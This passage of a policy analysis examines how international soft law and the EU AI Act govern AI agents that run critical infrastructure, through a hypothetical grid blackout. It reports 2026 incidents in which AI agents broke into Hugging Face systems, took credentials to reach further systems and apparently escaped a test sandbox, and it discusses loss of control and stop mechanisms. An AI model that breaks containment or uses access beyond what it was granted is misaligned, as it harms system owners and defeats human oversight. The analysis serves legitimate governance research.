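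The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They apply to "AI actors", which include organisations that deploy or operate AI. The revised text calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, through which people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a runtime control. The principles do not specify how quickly the override must work, who must be able to use it, or what the equipment should do afterwards.

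In October 2023, the G7 published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists offensive cyber capabilities and a system's capacity to control physical equipment and interfere with critical infrastructure among the risks companies should test for. No other text in this group connects AI to infrastructure so directly. Under the code, companies also should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but each company decides for itself what counts as substantial.

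Since 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Outsiders can then compare what a company said with what it did, which is useful after an incident. For agents, the questionnaire could include questions about permissions, monitoring and working stop mechanisms, but its value would still depend on how candidly companies answered.

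The table puts the six test questions to each text.

| Text | Whom does it bind? | Does it reach infrastructure? | Does it govern actions at runtime? | Does it prohibit anything? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | Nobody; it addresses governments and, more loosely, companies | Not by name | Only through general calls for monitoring and oversight | It asks users to stop using AI that poses undue risks to human rights | Nobody | Criticism |
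| Global Digital Compact | Nobody; governments made political commitments | No rule for agents | Human oversight in general terms | No rule for agents | The Assembly reviews progress | Criticism |
| Resolution 79/325 | UN bodies and Panel candidates | No | No; oversight is a topic for discussion | No | The Panel studies AI but inspects nobody | Nothing for deployers |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Nobody; it mainly addresses governments | No specific rule | Final human decision where effects are hard to reverse | Social scoring and mass surveillance, as a recommendation | Governments report on themselves | Criticism |
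| OECD AI Principles | Nobody; they address governments and AI actors | No specific rule | Override, repair and safe decommissioning | No | No one inspects individual systems | Criticism |
| Hiroshima code | Nobody; it addresses developers | Yes, as a risk to test for | Mostly testing, with some monitoring after release | Uses that pose substantial risks, as voluntary guidance | The company, through its own report | Loss of trust |

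### The grid example under soft law

Suppose everyone in the grid example tries to follow these texts. The company in A tests whether its agent can interfere with infrastructure, as the Hiroshima code recommends. It finds that the agent can open breakers, which is what the grid company is paying for it to do. The test would have to show when the agent opens them wrongly, but the code does not specify any conditions to test, such as faulty sensors.

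To apply the UNESCO Recommendation, the grid company in C has to decide whether opening a breaker is hard to reverse. Staff can often close a breaker again within minutes, but restoring a large area after a blackout takes much longer, and a patient who depends on electrical equipment may not survive that long. A cautious company would therefore require human approval before the agent switches the link to D. Another company could reasonably conclude from the same sentence that switching is reversible. For load balancing, which is too fast for human approval, the Recommendation includes no substitute, such as fixed limits on what the agent may do.

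The OECD Principles seem to call for a way for the grid company to stop the agent, and the word "safely" suggests that stopping it must not make matters worse. But the principles do not mention a fallback state or address whether the data centre in B should shut down its servers.

After the blackout, D can ask for an explanation. Resolution 78/265 encourages "effective redress and accountability" for people harmed by automated decisions, and D can quote this to the governments of A and C. It can raise the case at the Dialogue in May, and the Panel could write a brief about it. But the Panel's Hugging Face brief relied on disclosures by both companies and on METR's investigation. If the company in A and the grid company in C refused to release their logs, the Panel would have no way to get them. The UN's voluntary cyber norms are more specific about how states should act towards infrastructure,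 but they do not bind the companies either.

The texts could still have an effect if someone made them binding in advance. For example, the grid company could write the OECD's override principle into its purchase contract, with a time limit and a required fallback state. The provider would then owe a contractual duty to the grid company, though D would not be a party to the contract.

### For and against soft law

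Supporters of soft law point to its speed. The Panel published its brief 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and governments negotiating a treaty could hardly have agreed on a text in that time. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, argued in Geneva that governments and companies should adopt safeguards for children without waiting for all 193 member states to agree on a common structure. The same reasoning applies to a grid company that could restrict an agent's permissions immediately. But UN processes can also be slow. Almost 17 months passed between the decision to create the Panel and the start of its members' terms.

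Membership is a better argument. *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (Global Issues, 2025) cites a 2024 UN report, which found that 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international AI governance initiatives of recent years and only seven, all developed, belonged to all of them. Country D might well be among the 118. It would have no say over a G7 code that applies to the provider of its neighbour's agent, but it has a vote in the General Assembly.

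Wide membership does not guarantee the support of the countries where most agents come from. The United States, which had introduced resolution 78/265, voted against appointing the Panel's members in 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and that the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The divided vote on the Russian draft also suggests that consensus on AI has become harder to reach. It does not show that 57 countries reject the Panel, because some may have objected to the draft's wording or to Russia as its sponsor. The European Union's members, for instance, had welcomed the Panel's creation.

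Governments can also turn soft law into binding rules later. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Nuclear safety offers an even closer precedent. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that could cross a border. It took the Chernobyl disaster for governments to adopt a binding convention on early notification in 1986, but they could use the guidelines as a starting point.

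In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. In the same speech, he mentioned comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Twenty-two countries had called for independent supervision in a September declaration. But Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

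The main argument against relying on soft law is that a company can ignore it when following it becomes expensive. A deployer under commercial pressure may give its agent wider permissions and report incidents late without breaking any of these texts. Governments can also point to a declaration as evidence of action and put off legislation. Turning a voluntary text into binding law works only if the text contains something precise enough to enforce. The nuclear guidelines dealt with a specific event and the notice other countries should receive. A treaty that copied the present AI texts would oblige states to promote human oversight but would not specify which commands an agent may send to a breaker or how soon D must hear about a failure.

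## What does the EU AI Act require of the general-purpose models behind agents?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, creates duties for companies, unlike a UN resolution, and the European Commission can fine those that breach them. Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose AI models, which most agents run on. They took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Besides documentation, the articles require providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. All of these duties fall on the model's provider, so a grid company that gives an agent access to its breakers has none under these articles.

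The Act also regulates AI systems, the products that companies build around a model, so an agent usually falls under two sets of rules. Staes-Polet (2025) makes this point in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, which presents the research behind *Ahead of the Curve*, a report from the non-profit The Future Society. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms this but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

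### Which models fall under the stricter rules

The Act imposes some duties on every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through the products built on them. Under *Article 51*, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model falls in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

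Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

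*Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this notice can be due before the model is finished. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The model's autonomy and use of tools can be the deciding factors, so the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually good at acting as an agent.

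It may need to use this power, because computing power is a poor measure of what a model can reach. The Toronto worm showed that an open model from 2025 can spread through a test network. The threshold could also soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the stricter duties. They warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

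### Transparency duties

*Article 53* sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out.

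Critics who say the regime requires only transparency are therefore roughly right about ordinary models. Even that transparency does not extend to every infrastructure company. In the grid example, the company in A can obtain documentation from the model's provider because it builds the agent. The grid company in C only uses the finished agent, so Article 53 gives it no right to the same documents. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies like the one in A can complain to the Commission if a model's provider breaks the rules.

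### Safety duties

The critics are wrong about models with systemic risk. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four duties for their providers:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
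- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

Only the third duty is mainly about transparency. A provider that documented a serious risk in detail but did nothing about it would breach the second. However, Article 55 does not set a maximum failure rate or name any action that a model must never take, so two providers could both comply even if one's model were much safer than the other's. The cybersecurity duty covers theft and sabotage of the model, but not break-ins by the model, such as those in 2026.

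### The Code of Practice

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*.

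The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four risks that signatories must always examine. Two concern harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other two are more relevant to agents. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. "Cyber offence" covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and its description focuses on how a model might help malicious people.

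The Code treats autonomy and tool access as sources of risk and does not include them in this list of four. Other sources include long-term planning, the ability to control physical systems, collusion with other AI models, and access to "physical systems including critical infrastructure". A signatory has to consider these sources when it works out how harm might happen, but it may still sell a model that has all of them.

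For each of the four named risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and decides which safeguards each tier requires. It tests the model under conditions that match the expected use, including the tools an agent would have. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

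This is the closest the EU's model rules come to a red line, but the company decides where that line is. The AI Office receives the company's justification and can challenge it. The Code also requires testing by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched and found nobody qualified.

### Reporting deadlines

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", but the Code sets fixed deadlines for the first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

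| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

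The Code allows for exceptional circumstances. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August 2026. If the five-day deadline had applied from then, a first report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But that report would have gone to regulators in Brussels, and the Code does not require signatories to notify the victim. Nor does it require a separate report for a near miss, although signatories must take near misses into account in their risk assessments. The attempt to insert malicious code during AISI's tests, which a human maintainer rejected, could count as a near miss.

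The two-day deadline also applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. The Commission published draft guidance on the same phrase in September 2025, but for high-risk AI systems rather than models. According to *Serious incident reporting*, a summary by the vendor Standard Intelligence, the draft counts a disruption as irreversible if, for example, infrastructure needs rebuilding or specialised equipment is damaged beyond repair. A blackout that ends after six hours might not qualify. The provider would then have 10 days to report it if someone had died, or 15 days if there was other serious harm. These longer deadlines seem ill-suited to a power grid, where a fault in a widely used agent could recur elsewhere the next day.

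The same draft defines causation more broadly. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and it includes indirect effects (European Commission, 2025). An agent that misled an engineer into opening a breaker could therefore count as a cause of the resulting harm.

### The provider does not grant the permissions

A model provider usually cannot see which breakers a customer has connected to an agent. The grid company can, but Article 55 places no duty on it. To address this, the Code requires signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software and systems into which others will integrate the model. However, the Code also states that the chapter concerns models, not AI systems.

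The Future Society concluded that the Act as a whole divides responsibility among model providers, the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. According to Staes-Polet, its researchers used this division to match specific governance measures to the Act's articles. This is a fair reading of the Act's structure, although how much the Act requires of a grid company depends on whether the agent counts as a high-risk AI system.

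Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) are more critical in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, a newer analysis from the same organisation. They conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Under the Act, they note, only model providers must address misuse such as automated cyberattacks, while those who build agents have only general cybersecurity duties. They also want the AI Office to explain how far model providers must foresee the agents that others will build, and what would count as adequate protection against loss of control.

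Their third question for the AI Office concerns harm that arises only when agents interact, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. The Code mentions such interactions as a source of risk but, as Gardhouse and Oueslati note, gives no guidance on controlling them. The problem is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Nugteren observes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that decisions about how to design and deploy multi-agent systems are spread across several organisations. One company may then have no record of what another company's agent told its own agent.

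### Do the rules cover internal use and testing?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. If so, the Act did not cover the internal research model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

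Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes from a simulation by accident does not fit this definition well, so it may still be exempt.

Parts of the Act also support a broader reading. Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission before training ends, which would be odd if a provider had no duties until the first sale. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but this is weaker evidence because it could mean only the development of models that later reach the market.

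Under the Act's preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise counts certain internal uses, such as processes essential to a product that the company sells. A company whose engineers rely on its best unreleased model every day might therefore already have duties. However, a sandbox test is much harder to describe as putting a system into service, and a preamble can guide interpretation but cannot create a duty by itself.

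In October 2026 a Commission official proposed a middle position, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches this far. Their doubts are understandable, since "placing on the market" normally means supplying something commercially, and an agent that breaks into a server supplies nothing. The official's position also has the practical weakness that providers would have no duty under these articles to contain a model before it escapes.

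The Commission has a better case if the model was already on sale in the EU, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have been. Its provider then had to assess the risks of developing and using it, and a badly isolated test could be evidence that the provider had not done so properly. The case is harder to make for the internal research model. Signatories of the Code such as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, which may be more than the Act requires. But the Commission can impose fines only for breaches of the Act, and no court has yet decided how far the Act extends.

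### An action already in progress

Some of the safeguards in the Code could, at least in principle, stop an agent that is about to open a breaker, which a risk report cannot do. The Code suggests monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which can happen while an agent is working, and tools for monitoring incidents among groups of agents. These are only examples, so a signatory can choose other safeguards if they make the risk acceptable.

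A filter run by the model's provider would also have trouble catching harmful commands to infrastructure. It might detect stolen passwords or malicious code, but a command to open a circuit breaker looks the same whether the line is overloaded or a faulty sensor has reported an overload. Someone with independent data on the grid has to check the command.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that the Act's rules for high-risk systems treat stopping an AI system as straightforward. Agents can act faster than people can follow, some of their actions cannot be undone, and there may be no clearly defined safe state to return to. Many industrial systems have such a state, so this objection is weaker for a power grid than for an agent that places orders or transfers money. But engineers have to design that state into the equipment, and Articles 51 to 55 do not require anyone to do so.

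### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model for its own tests, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to begin with informal technical discussions, which had been going on for a year by August 2026.

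The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model.

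Questions about the break-ins came later, and accounts of the timing differ. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report from 14 October that the AI Office had sent the companies requests for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 9 November the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said specific questions about incidents had gone to both companies the previous Friday. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

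The Code's two-day and five-day reporting deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring has more time than one that watches its agents closely. This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on self-reporting. Failing to monitor models may breach other parts of the Code, but the AI Office would first have to discover the failure.

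Punto Informatico described the requests as an investigation, but according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the answers. Newsit also relays a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or slip to January. The sources suggested the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. By early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine, a recall or a finding that either company had broken these rules.

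Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the legal basis is uncertain. Limited staffing may also be a factor. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, because understanding the most advanced models takes rare technical skills. An investigation could also worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

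### The grid example under the model rules

Suppose country C is in the EU, and the agent runs on a model with systemic risk whose provider sells it there and has signed the Code. If the provider is a separate company from the one in A, it has to give the company in A documentation and consider what could happen if customers connect the model to critical infrastructure. Its tests should reflect the tools such an agent would have. These duties apply even though the data centre is in B, because they depend on the model being sold in the EU.

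The faulty-sensor case is still easy to miss because the agent only makes a mistake, which neither loss of control nor cyber offence describes well. The Code lists poor reliability as a source of risk and mentions risks to critical sectors, but a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models. The provider could argue that a much simpler program would have made the same mistake given the same reading. If the Commission accepted this, the provider would have no duty under Article 55 to address the risk.

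After the blackout, the provider must report once it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, and within two days if the damage is serious and irreversible. The provider may find out only if the company in A or the grid company tells it. The report goes to the AI Office and perhaps to national authorities. If D is outside the EU, these articles don't entitle its government to a copy.

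The Commission can then ask whether the provider assessed the risk properly. The blackout alone does not put the provider in breach, but if the assessment was inadequate, the Commission can fine the provider and order changes to the model. These articles do not allow the Commission to order the grid company to cut off the agent's access to the breakers on the link to D, although that would be the quickest way to prevent a second blackout.

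## What does EU law require of AI that helps run critical infrastructure?

The EU AI Act sets detailed rules for AI systems that it classes as "high-risk", which include some of the AI that runs critical infrastructure. Unlike the rules for models, these rules bind the grid company that uses an agent as well as the company that builds it. They require a way for people to stop the system. But they will not apply to infrastructure until 2 December 2027, and whether they cover an agent depends on the purpose for which the provider sells it. Until then, operators mainly have to follow EU laws on cybersecurity and resilience, which apply regardless of the technology used.

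### When a system is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk. Its second point covers systems that the provider intends as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The resilience directive covers more sectors, including health, wastewater, food and space, according to Sharma and Pursiainen. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* does include a system that predicts sewage overflows among its high-risk examples, but only because an overflow could affect drinking water.

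The main test is whether the system is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, rewrote the definition of that term. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of performance, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

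The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 are narrower. They require the system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting danger, limiting damage or controlling another safety system, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Recital 55 in the Act's preamble adds that the infrastructure can function without such components. Taken literally, these conditions would cover a fire alarm in a data centre but not an agent on which a whole grid depends, which makes little sense as safety policy. The Omnibus's wording on failure should carry more weight because it is in the Act's articles and is newer than the draft. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

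For a system to be high-risk, the draft also requires that the company using it be a designated critical entity. The same agent could then be high-risk at one grid company but not at a smaller one. McCann FitzGerald notes that a company need not tell its supplier about its designation, although it can demand compliance in its purchase terms. A provider may therefore not know whether its product is high-risk.

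The table shows the probable classification of common functions for a designated grid company. The answers for switching and load balancing are inferred from the definition, and the rest follow the Commission's examples.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens breakers to prevent an overload | Yes | It protects people and equipment directly |
| Balances load on its own | Probably | A provider may call this optimisation, but a failure could endanger people |
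| Forecasts demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No | Staff decide what to do, and other safeguards exist |
| Detects anomalies in grid data | Unclear | The Commission has examples on both sides |
| Watches the perimeter of a site through cameras | Yes | It protects the site physically |
| Watches the communication network for intruders | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

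The Commission's draft guidelines give two examples of anomaly detection that are hard to tell apart. A system that supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but one that finds anomalies for a human operator to check is not. Yet Addleshaw Goddard explain that, under the same guidelines, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class. An agent that operates breakers itself is more clearly high-risk, because the Commission treats a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, and opening a breaker can do at least as much harm.

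The cybersecurity exclusion is also unclear for some agents. The Commission's example of an excluded system is a program that alerts staff to intruders and has no connection to the operational technology. An agent that responds to an intrusion by disconnecting a substation's controllers is harder to classify, because a false alarm could cut off power. The Omnibus's wording on failure seems to cover such an agent, but Recital 55 excludes anything that serves only cybersecurity.

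Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk and that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, detect departures from earlier decisions, or do preparatory work. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines treat a system that produces a specific recommendation as doing more than preparatory work. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure. An agent that sends commands to breakers could hardly qualify, but one that sorts maintenance reports might. The latter would need the exemption only if it counted as a safety component.

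### Agents that nobody sold for the grid

Many companies sell agents for general use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

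If the provider does exclude them and the grid company connects the agent to its breakers anyway, the grid company takes on the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access, but under the Omnibus it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The grid company would then have to document and assess an agent whose workings it may not be able to examine.

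An agent does not become high-risk under the Act by breaking into a grid from outside. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and no provider intends its coding agent to control another company's circuit breakers. The Act's infrastructure rules therefore do not cover break-ins like those of 2026, however much damage such an agent might do.

### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 lists the practices the Act bans outright, and none of them concerns infrastructure. The original eight include bans on manipulation, social scoring and certain uses of biometric data. The Omnibus added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026 and cover non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material.

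The new bans are still useful as a legislative model. They apply to a provider if its system is meant to produce such material, or if this is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A similar ban for infrastructure could apply to an agent whose provider never meant it to attack anything. However, it would probably still start only when the provider put the system on the market, unless legislators extended it to testing.

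### Risk management and changes after assessment

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life by identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reducing them to an acceptable level, and testing the system against metrics chosen in advance. Article 9 covers the faulty sensor in the grid example much better than the model rules do, because it isn't limited to risks specific to the most capable models. Foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems.

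The provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system. According to the Omnibus's preamble, biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can require assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes for authorising these bodies, which need not assess a grid agent covered by Annex III.

Changes after the assessment are harder to handle. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan in its assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If the grid company allows a read-only agent to open breakers, that would probably count. Smaller changes, such as access to one more database, may not, even if several of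 them together let the agent do something nobody has tested.

The definition also fits poorly when an agent gains access to more systems on its own. At Hugging Face, agents took credentials and used them to get into further systems. Nobody had modified the software, so the Act probably would not have required a new assessment even if the agents had been high-risk. The provider would still have had a duty to keep managing risks, but it would first have had to notice that the agents had gained this access.

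### Logging, oversight and robustness

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Software can record thousands of actions for investigators to read later, so logging works even when a system acts quickly, but it does not by itself stop any action. The Act requires records of events relevant to risk and monitoring, but does not specify that they must include every command or change of permission.

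Article 14 comes closest to a runtime control. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This goes well beyond the OECD's principle on override because it is binding and includes a fallback state.

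Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that the Act does not prohibit full automation, although a strict reading of Article 14 might rule out an agent that balances load too quickly for anyone to follow. They describe four degrees of oversight: no routine human involvement, a supervisor who can interrupt, a person who must approve each action, and people who set the goals and limits. A stop button is of little use when harm takes less than a second, so for the fastest tasks the provider can build in limits that the system cannot override. The Act lets the provider and deployer decide which form of oversight suits each task, so two grid companies could give the same agent very different amounts of freedom.

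Changing an agent's tools can also weaken the stop procedure. Halting the agent's software does not necessarily cancel commands it has already sent, or stop a second agent that is doing part of the job for it. Someone has to test the stop procedure again whenever the agent gains a new connection, but Article 14 does not expressly require this. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that constant alerts can overwhelm staff, especially when time is short.

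Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings, such as a false sensor reading. The provider may use backup or fail-safe plans or other means to achieve this. It must also protect the system against attempts to manipulate it, such as poisoned training data or deceptive inputs. These measures can work at machine speed because they are built into the system. However, they cover only the conditions the provider anticipated, and a new tool can introduce kinds of data the provider never tested.

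### What the grid company must do

Article 26 covers deployers, so it applies to the grid company that grants the permissions. The company must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor its operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, although a faulty reading from an otherwise suitable sensor might satisfy this wording.

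The duties in Article 26 continue after the agent's tools change, which makes them more useful than an assessment before sale. But they depend on the provider's instructions, and if those contain no limits on permissions, Article 26 does not supply any. Suspending use is also practical only if the grid company can run the network without the agent, and it may no longer have enough trained staff to do so a few years after automating the work.

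The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also built the underlying model, but leaves infrastructure systems to national authorities. In country C, the national authority would supervise the agent and the Commission would supervise the model. The national authority could order a recall, which under the Act includes disabling a system already in use. The Commission can also have a model recalled, but its powers under the model rules do not extend to the grid company's use of the agent.

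Article 73 gives the provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice sets the same deadline, and under both it is unclear whether short blackouts count. The grid company must inform the provider immediately. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider, Article 73 only requires it to report breaches of fundamental rights. The reporting duty applies however often the agent's tools have changed, because it depends on the harm.

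### What applies until December 2027

The Omnibus postponed these duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It took effect six days before the original date (law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This concern is reasonable, because a company cannot easily prove that its stop procedure is adequate without an agreed way to test it.

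The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act, but without those rules the duty seems to have nothing to apply to yet.

The delay can last much longer for some systems. If a provider puts even one unit of an agent on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version, and the high-risk duties apply only once the design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a privately owned grid company could use an old version indefinitely. Few agents stay unchanged for years, so a new model or a major new function may end the exemption quickly. But the prospect of losing the exemption also gives a company a reason to put off updates that would make the agent safer.

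Until then, the Act's prohibitions, rules for AI models and transparency duties apply. The transparency duties start on 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt (2026), but telling people that they are dealing with AI does not limit what an agent can do at a substation. The Act does not currently require a grid company to be able to stop its agent.

### Laws that apply whatever the technology

Three other EU laws partly cover AI in critical infrastructure. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive from 2022, requires companies in important sectors to manage risks to their networks and information systems. A template from the European Commission (2023) lists electricity producers and transmission and distribution companies among them. The companies' risk management measures must include access control, supply chain security, incident handling and plans for keeping services running. Management must approve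 these measures and can be held liable for breaches.

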